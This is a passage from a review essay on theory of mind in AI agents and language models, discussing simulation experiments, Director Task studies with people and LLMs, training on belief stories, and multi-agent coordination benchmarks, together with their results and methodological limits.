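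The player sees every event, so it never learns from its own experience what to believe after missing one. The researchers therefore also trained versions in which they hid random steps from the player, up to half of them by the middle of training. Each trial produced five such partial views, and a further module merged the resulting beliefs into one. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025) mention in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* that the player could also get experience of missing events by swapping roles with its rival.

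Sharing the treat or belief modules made no difference to transfer, while sharing the decision module or the whole system improved it slightly. Hiding steps helped the shared treat modules but not the others, and it sometimes stopped the player from fully learning its training trials. No version did consistently well on the Complex set.

These results count against a strong version of simulation theory, which holds that using one's own mind as a model is enough to understand others in new situations. Simulation may still be the right method, since the hand-written player also works by simulation and never makes a mistake. Unlike the learned versions, it can reliably work out which events the rival missed. An agent needs this information to simulate a rival correctly, however well it knows its own mind, and sharing a belief module doesn't provide it. A defender of simulation theory could reasonably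 reply that putting oneself in someone's place has always included working out what they can see from there, but would then have to explain how anyone learns to do that.

Another difficulty is that the player and its rival aren't quite alike. When the player misses a step, the hand-written belief rule assigns a 30% chance that the treats have moved, whereas the rival assumes that nothing has changed. The player also has to give way to the rival, which gives way to nobody. A player that relied too closely on its own case to simulate the rival would expect the rival to be more cautious than it is.

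The experiment tested one way of building simulation into small networks, which learned from correct answers instead of from living among other agents. It didn't include a comparable test of theory theory. Michelson's team suggests testing it by training a model to predict what rivals do, with feedback when it is wrong.

### When others want something different

Language models seem to judge others by themselves even when they have better evidence. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, with each side privately assigned points for different outcomes. They then gave the transcripts to a model acting as an outside reader and asked it which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. The reader also had its own private table of points, which was irrelevant to the question.

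The reader named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its points matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when its points were the inverse, although the transcript was the same. Guessing would give 20%, so the readers learned something from the conversation. But the 15-percentage-point difference can only have come from their own interests. A test in which everybody wants the same thing would have made these models look better at understanding others than they are.

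*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) sensibly proposes that an agent should use its own way of thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them, then correct its predictions as it sees what they do. Li's readers had evidence about the negotiator but still let their own preferences influence the answer.

### Learning from a record of oneself

An agent can also learn about others from its own experience without simulating them. A network could learn to estimate other agents' beliefs from correctly labelled examples, but nobody can observe those beliefs to label them. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the agent's own beliefs, which it can access. The agent can record what it believed and what it did, then use these records to train a separate network to estimate beliefs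 from behaviour. This network doesn't run the agent's own decision-making when it estimates another agent's beliefs. Rabinowitz's team had considered a similar approach for ToMnet but suspected that labels taken from an agent's own beliefs would be too biased.

Bianco's team adapted ToMnet to test the idea. An actor on an 11-by-11 grid looks for a target but sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself. The observer sees the whole map, including three other objects identical to the target, and up to five of the actor's past steps. It has to predict which square the actor is trying to reach. Only one of the observer's two versions also learns to predict the actor's beliefs, as a probability for each square. Both are tested on maps that weren't in their training. The table shows the largest gains from learning about beliefs in three conditions.

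| Condition | Training maps | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test trials | 25 | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Actor can't see the target yet | 15 | 51.1% | 58.2% |
| Other objects lie in line with the target, which the actor can see | 120 | 43.8% | 56.7% |

The gain is small overall but larger when the actor is still searching, which makes sense because a searching actor's behaviour depends more on its beliefs. These are the best results from many combinations of conditions and training sizes, so the typical benefit is smaller.

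Bianco's team also tested the observers on actors unlike those they had trained on, making some worse at planning and others faster or slower. The observers' accuracy fell as the actors became more different, especially when the actors were slow, but learning about beliefs still helped in most cases. The team concludes that an observer doesn't have to be very similar to the agent it watches, contrary to what simulation theory might suggest.

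The study's results are encouraging for new maps and moderately different actors, but its test of beliefs is easier than Standoff's. The objects never move, so an actor may not know where the target is but never has an outdated belief about its location. In the main experiments, the same planner produced both the training examples and the behaviour to predict, so the "self" and the "other" were as alike as possible, which is the most favourable case for learning from oneself.

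In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), agents that kept their own beliefs separate from their estimate of a partner's cooperated better at avoiding collisions and foraging for apples than agents without this ability. The designers built in the separation, so the result shows that it is useful but not that an agent would learn it. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (2026) describes a learned conversion of an agent's own belief into an estimate of another's. *MetaMind* (2026) comes closest to the problem of transfer, with a method for adapting to a new partner from short stretches of its behaviour, without labels for the partner's beliefs. However, an agent could adapt well to new partners and still handle new combinations of events badly, or the reverse.

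### Training language models on belief stories

Language models start with far more knowledge about people than the Standoff networks, which might help them transfer better. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. They used reinforcement learning to train it on three collections of theory-of-mind questions, separately and in every combination, rewarding each correct answer.

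The model's accuracy on false-belief questions about conversations rose from 27% to 91.5% when it trained only on the collection they came from. But on OpenToM, which it hadn't trained on, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. The benefit also disappeared when the form of the question changed. When the model had to list the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation, instead of answering a two-way question, it scored 40.9% after this training and 43% before.

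HiToM, another of the collections, has questions of increasing depth. A first-order question is about where Anna thinks an object is, a second-order question is about where Anna thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
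| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model's success in the last row probably doesn't show that it had learned to reason about nested beliefs, even though it had never practised fourth-order questions. It did better on these than on questions about what a single character thinks, and a model that worked through the beliefs one inside another should find the deeper questions harder. Training only on fourth-order questions also nearly halved its accuracy on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam offer the more plausible explanation that the stories come from templates, and that the model found regularities in them that happen to be more useful for the deeper questions. A held-out test can therefore mislead when its questions share such regularities with the training questions.

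*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave small Qwen models more guidance by training them to write a short if–then rule before each answer, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". Average accuracy across four collections of questions was 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely and 45.5% without training. However, the test questions came from the same four collections as the training questions, and Sarangi and Salam's model had also improved greatly under those conditions.

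Oh's team tested whether the rules helped another model, GPT-4o-mini. Rules from the larger Qwen models mostly raised its accuracy, which suggests that those rules contained real information about the stories. Rules from the two smallest models lowered its accuracy, even though training had raised those models' own scores on most of the collections. The reward depended only on the right answer and format, so a model could earn the full reward with a rule that made no sense.

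## Acting on another's view: the Director Task

The Director Task tests whether an agent can take someone's view into account when acting on their request, which is a different ability from predicting what that person will do. Nora needs this ability when Karl asks for "the largest block" and she has to decide what to hand him.

### The candle in the blocked slot

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, put an upright 4 × 4 grid of slots on a table between a participant and a "director", who was an assistant following a script, though the participant didn't know this. The director had a photograph showing where the objects should end up, and told the participant what to move. Some slots had closed backs, so the director couldn't see into them. Participants knew about the blocked view because they had played director themselves in a practice round.

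Each round's script included a request that referred to one object from the director's side and another from the participant's. In one round, the participant could see three candles, the smallest of them in a slot blocked from the director's view. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. In control rounds, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle.

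The 20 participants reached for the hidden object on 23% of the critical trials. On 6% they corrected themselves in time, and on 17% they picked it up and moved it. They never reached for the monkey. The hidden candle also increased the median time they took to settle on the right object, from 2.1 seconds in the control rounds to 2.8 seconds.

Some participants may have lost track of which slots the director could see into, so in a second experiment, 40 other participants put the hidden objects into the blocked slots themselves. Those slots stayed the same throughout. These participants still reached for the hidden object on 20% of trials.

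Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, conclude that adults don't reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what other people do, although they have had a sophisticated one since about age six. That is a fair description of a 20% error rate, but people made the other 80% of their choices correctly even though the hidden object was always the best match for the words. The script may also have caused some of the errors. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted directors with unscripted ones and argues that the scripted requests were uncooperative, because they gave the listener less information than a helpful speaker would. A director who knows that the listener can see extra objects has a reason to be more specific than "the small candle".

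### Ignoring the blocked slots

A participant could avoid all these errors with a behaviour rule of ignoring whatever is in a blocked slot. To test how hard that would be, Ian Apperly's group compared people who followed an on-screen director with people who followed an arbitrary rule to ignore objects on a dark background, which excluded the same objects. The hidden objects interfered more when people were following the director, as Rubio-Fernández (2016) recounts in *The director task*. In a related study led by Iroise Dumontheil, adolescents made more errors than adults with a director but not with the rule. So people don't reliably turn the director's view into a rule about slots, even though they would do better if they did.

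Apperly's group took the difference as a sign that using another person's perspective takes effort. Santiesteban's group disagreed, having replaced the director with a picture of a camera and found similar performance in both autistic and non-autistic adults. They argued that people work out where the objects lie relative to whatever is on the other side of the grid, without needing to think about a mind. Rubio-Fernández challenges this argument by pointing out that the on-screen director is also only a picture, so people may have treated it like the camera because neither knew anything.

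Her own experiment used 21 pairs of people, none of whom worked for the experimenter. The director and the follower each saw a 2 × 2 grid of pictures on a screen. One cell in the follower's grid was grey, and the follower had been told that the director saw nothing there. In the second half of the session, the director did see a picture there on some trials. For example, the director might see both an orange fish and a blue one, and ask for "the orange fish". The follower saw the blue fish in the grey cell, and so had reason to wonder why the director hadn't just said "the fish".

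Sixteen of the 21 followers became suspicious that the director could see into the grey cell, and all 16 could give examples. Four noticed nothing odd and reported that they had tried to ignore the grey cell. Yet every follower clicked on the right picture every time. The four who ignored the cell were thinking least about what the director knew, but by the usual measures they would look like the best perspective takers in the study, because the hidden object was least likely to distract them.

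This shows that selective attention can be enough to pass, but not how many people in the earlier studies relied on it. A single grey cell is much easier to ignore than several slots in a grid of sixteen. The questionnaire also asked followers directly whether they had suspected anything, which may have encouraged a few to say they had.

Rubio-Fernández makes a broader objection that matters a good deal for the tests on machines. People can talk about things they can't currently see, as Karl might if he had looked behind the partition earlier. A participant in the Director Task must nonetheless assume that the director knows only what is in view, and hesitating over that assumption isn't always a mistake.

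### Shelves in pictures and in text

Prunty and colleagues gave a version of the task to the same four OpenAI models that took their Rotating Figure Task. The model sees a set of shelves with 16 cells, some of them closed at the back. A user on the far side asks for an item, such as "the smallest star", and the model has to name the right cell. Each of the 8,000 arrangements also has a text version, which lists the contents of every cell and has the word "BLOCKED" in those the user can't see into.

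The table gives estimated accuracy for both forms together. It leaves out requests that depended on the user's left and right.

| Model | No hidden item fits the request | A hidden item also fits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% |
| o3 | 98% | 59% |

When an item hidden from the director fitted the request, the models' accuracy fell from 95% to 42% with text and from 74% to 29% with pictures. Difficulty interpreting pictures therefore can't be the main problem, because a model given text only has to process a label.

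Prunty and colleagues call this a failure of Level 2 perspective taking, since the model has to suppress its own view. But working out which cells the user can see requires only Level 1, and is very easy in the text version. The models seem to have more trouble using that information to interpret the request. The study can't confirm this because it didn't test whether the models knew which items the user could see. They may have missed what "BLOCKED" meant for the user, or understood it and failed to apply it.

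Rubio-Fernández's objection is weaker here. In the published example, the instructions state that the user has never seen the shelves before and doesn't know where anything is. A model with those instructions has no good reason to think the user means a hidden item.

Some requests used the user's left and right instead, such as "the leftmost" item "from my point of view". When no hidden item interfered, the four models averaged 28% on these, against at least 84% on comparable requests that didn't require the user's left and right. The exception was o3, which stayed above 96%. So o3 could swap left and right for someone on the other side of the shelves, but it still often chose an item that this person couldn't see.

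### Right about the view, wrong about the block

To find out whether a model can identify what the director sees but fails to use that information, a test has to measure both abilities. Zhang and colleagues did so with the coloured blocks and partition described earlier, giving nine models three separate prompts for each of 12 scenes. The first asked which blocks the director could see. The second asked only which block to move when the director said, for instance, "move the largest block to the right". The third asked both questions, visibility first. The researchers took the majority answer from three attempts.

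| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after the visibility question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

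Gemini 3.0 Pro accounts for almost all of the 12.0%. Seven of the other eight models never chose the right block when given only the request, and across all nine models, 77.8% of answers named the block that the director couldn't see. Asking about visibility first greatly improved some models' results but didn't help GPT-5.4.

Two controls, run on seven of the nine models, show that the models understood the words. In the first, Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, which made the largest block the right answer, and all seven models scored 12 out of 12. In the second, they put the partition back but moved the director to the model's side of the table, where the partition hid nothing from the director. Six models scored 12 and Grok 4.3 scored 11.

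Gemini 3.0 Pro was perfect in both the main test and the second control. A model that had learned to ignore any block behind a partition would have been perfect in the main test but done badly in this control, so Gemini's choice must have depended on where the director stood. Adding a fourth block made little difference to most models. Gemini still scored 12, and only Grok 4.3 improved, from 0 to 3.

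The comparison with people is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score for choosing a block from the score for reporting what the director sees. This gap averages 0.59 for the models. They take the human gaps from published studies, and reconstruct them from other figures where a study didn't report them. The gaps are about 0.44 for adults, 0.34 for autistic adults, and 0.59 to 0.72 for children and adolescents, with the smallest gap in the oldest group. They conclude that the models make the egocentric error like children rather than adults.

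But a gap doesn't measure how well anyone does the task. Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 0.42, the closest of the nine models to the ordinary adults, yet it never chose the right block when given the request alone. Gemini 3.0 Pro has a gap of zero because it made no mistakes, which puts it nearest to the autistic adults. The human figures also come from different versions of the task. An adult gap of 0.44 means that people erred on at least 44% of the critical trials. That is about twice the adult error rate in Keysar's first experiment or in the study by Epley's group, where adults reached for the hidden object on 24% of trials and young children on 52%.

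With 12 scenes, one answer changes a model's score by more than eight percentage points. This makes small differences between models meaningless, but it hardly affects how to interpret a model's rise from 0 to 12 correct answers.

### When the question changes the choice

Guo and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Zhang's study, tested whether asking a model what the director can see affects which block it then chooses. If it does, a correct report followed by a wrong choice isn't clear evidence that the model knows the director's view but doesn't use it. They used the 160 scenes in which most models had reported the visible blocks accurately. In every scene, the partition hides the largest block from the director, who asks the model to "move the largest block". The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one prompt also asked which blocks the director can see.

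The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block, out of 800 replies per prompt. The prompt for the last column keeps the visibility question and adds a sentence stating that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to those in view.

| Model | Request alone | With the visibility question | With the question and the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
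| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.3% | Not tested |

Asking six GPT models what the director could see raised their choices of the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra went from almost never choosing the hidden block to nearly always choosing it, even though it usually reported the director's view correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even when asked the question.

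Guo and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. To check whether any extra question would distract the models, they asked some of them how many blocks were on the table instead of asking the visibility question. This changed how often the GPT models chose the hidden block by at most 5.4 points. The visibility question might also have drawn attention to the hidden block, but then it should have had a similar effect when the second question was which block the director *meant*. With that second question, it added at most 3.6 points.

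Having the information in the prompt was also not enough. When the prompt stated which blocks the director could see, only one of four models, GPT-6 Sol, chose the hidden block more often, by about 21 points. On all four, asking which blocks the director could see raised choices of the hidden block by at least 28 points more than stating it did. The effect of asking also didn't depend on the model writing its report before its choice. On three GPT models, it appeared both when the visibility question came second and when it came in an earlier turn of the conversation.

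Guo and colleagues favour an explanation from survey research. When people are asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole, and the two questions are introduced together, they tend to answer the second as if it excluded the relationship. They assume nobody would ask for the same thing twice. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view.

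The reasoning that Qwen3.8-27B returns with its answers supports this. With the visibility question, it took "the largest block" to mean the largest one visible to the model in 39% of its replies, compared with 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 replies in which it chose the hidden block, its reasoning stated that the director couldn't see that block. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but Qwen's reasoning fits the results of changing the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked which number the director *wants* the model to move, the six GPT models chose the hidden block less often, by 12 to 76 percentage points. When it asked for the number "on the block that you will move", four of the six chose the hidden block more often.

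The added sentence had the largest effect. With the original prompt, the six GPT models gave a correct report but chose the hidden block in 11% to 83% of replies, depending on the model. With the sentence added, every model did this in less than 1% of replies. Neither half of the sentence was enough on its own. GPT-5.6 Luna still made the error in 16% of replies when given only the part about what the director knows, and GPT-6 Luna made it in 11% when given only the part about what the director's words refer to.

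Stating all this still didn't make the six GPT models reliable. They moved the correct block in 53% to 96% of replies, because they often took "largest" to mean the visible block with the largest number painted on it. They misunderstood the word rather than the director's view, but the person asking would still get the wrong block.

### How much does the wording excuse?

The original prompt never stated that the director was unaware of the hidden block, so Rubio-Fernández's argument could justify choosing it. Guo and colleagues tested this by asking the models which blocks the director *knows* are on the table. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of choosing the hidden block fell from 92% to 6%, so its earlier choices may have reflected an assumption that the director knew about it. But the director can't be asking for a block she doesn't know exists, and GPT-6 Sol and the two Luna models still chose the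 hidden block in 36% to 47% of the replies in which they had left it off the list of blocks she knew about.

When asked what the director wanted, GPT-5.6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 44% of replies and GPT-6 Luna in 63%. That question leaves little room for answering from the model's own view, so these look like real failures to use the director's perspective. The rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 2% or less, so a misunderstanding of the question explains nearly all of their earlier errors.

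Even the misunderstanding is a weakness, though. If someone asked Nora which blocks Karl can see and Karl then asked for the largest, the earlier question shouldn't make her hand him a block he has never seen. We don't know whether people make the same mistake, because nobody has tested them with the paired prompts. A test that asks for a report and scores the accompanying action should also include a version that asks for the action alone.

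### Why asking helped in one study and hurt in the other

The visibility question raised the share of correct choices from 12.0% to 59.3% in Zhang's study but lowered it for most models in Guo's. GPT-5.5 is the only model in both studies, and its scores show where the results differ.

| GPT-5.5 chose the right block | Request alone | With the visibility question |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
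| Guo and colleagues | 93% | 80% |

With the question, GPT-5.5's results in the two studies are almost the same. Without it, the model's score was at the minimum in Zhang's study and near the maximum in Guo's.

The starting points probably differ because only Guo's models could reason before replying. Zhang's models could write down what the director could see before choosing only in their reply to the visibility question. In Guo's study, Qwen3.8-27B worked out the director's view in 751 of 800 replies even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The question adds no useful information for a model that already does this, but it can still change how the model understands the request.

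This explanation is untested. The scenes, wording and labels differed too, and Guo and colleagues say their data can't show which difference matters. A simple check would be to run their prompts with reasoning switched off. If reasoning is the cause, the question should start to help.

### Predicting others and acting well with them

The same gap appears outside the Director Task. SimpleToM, a collection of short stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues, has separate questions about what a character is aware of and what the character will do. In Karl's case, one question would be whether he knows that the large block is in Nora's bag, and the other where he will look for it. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was far more accurate on the first question than on the second. Giving models their own answer to the first question raised their scores on the second by 30 to 33 points. The models evidently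 had the information but didn't use it unprompted.

SimpleToM still tests only predictions. In a 2025 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they mostly test only this ability. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict or report what others think, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to act well on that information. Good predictions don't always lead to good actions, as Ackerman's game also showed.

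In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both abilities on the same tasks. Teams of language-model agents, mostly two or three to a team, work in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, can send only a few messages, and has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. The team succeeds if everything ends up in its proper state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent questions such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

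An agent might fail a task for reasons unrelated to other minds, such as being unable to find its way around a house. The researchers therefore kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had everyone's private information. They sorted the tasks into a standard set and a hard set, both written by a language model. The examples given to that model were mostly tasks that current models had failed, and the examples for the hard set included more of these.

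| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: beliefs reported | Hard: task done | Hard: beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

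(The last three models have missing attempts, which count as failures.)

The paper's main claim concerns the hard set, where the models averaged 45.0% on the questions about beliefs but no model completed any task on all three attempts. The score of zero adds little to the low averages in the table. Judging by the percentages, each set has 40 tasks, and a model with an 8% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all three in only about one task in 2,000.

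The gap between reporting and acting also depends on the task set. It disappears on the standard set, where models averaged 19% on both and five of the seven did no better at reporting beliefs than at completing tasks. The hard tasks came from a process designed to produce tasks that models fail to complete, which partly explains their low completion rate. Oddly, the questions about beliefs were easier on the hard set. If those tasks were hard because they required a better understanding of teammates, one would expect the questions to be harder there.

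A whole task is also a much stricter test than a single question. If a team has to get ten decisions right, such as whom to tell and when, and gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete only about 11% of its tasks (0.8^10). A low score can therefore come from agents that take account of each other fairly well, but not reliably enough to complete a whole task.

The agents' actions are the best evidence that they failed to use what they knew. Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven cases, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but passed it on only after the partner had guessed wrong. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. Another agent sent two messages asking a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter.

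Asking about beliefs only at the end avoids the problem that Guo's team found, since a question can't influence actions that have already happened. But the agent's answer may not reflect what it understood when it had to act. For example, an agent might realise that its partner never knew which cabinet was right only after the partner has used the wrong one. It can then answer the question correctly, even though it didn't know this in time to send the message.
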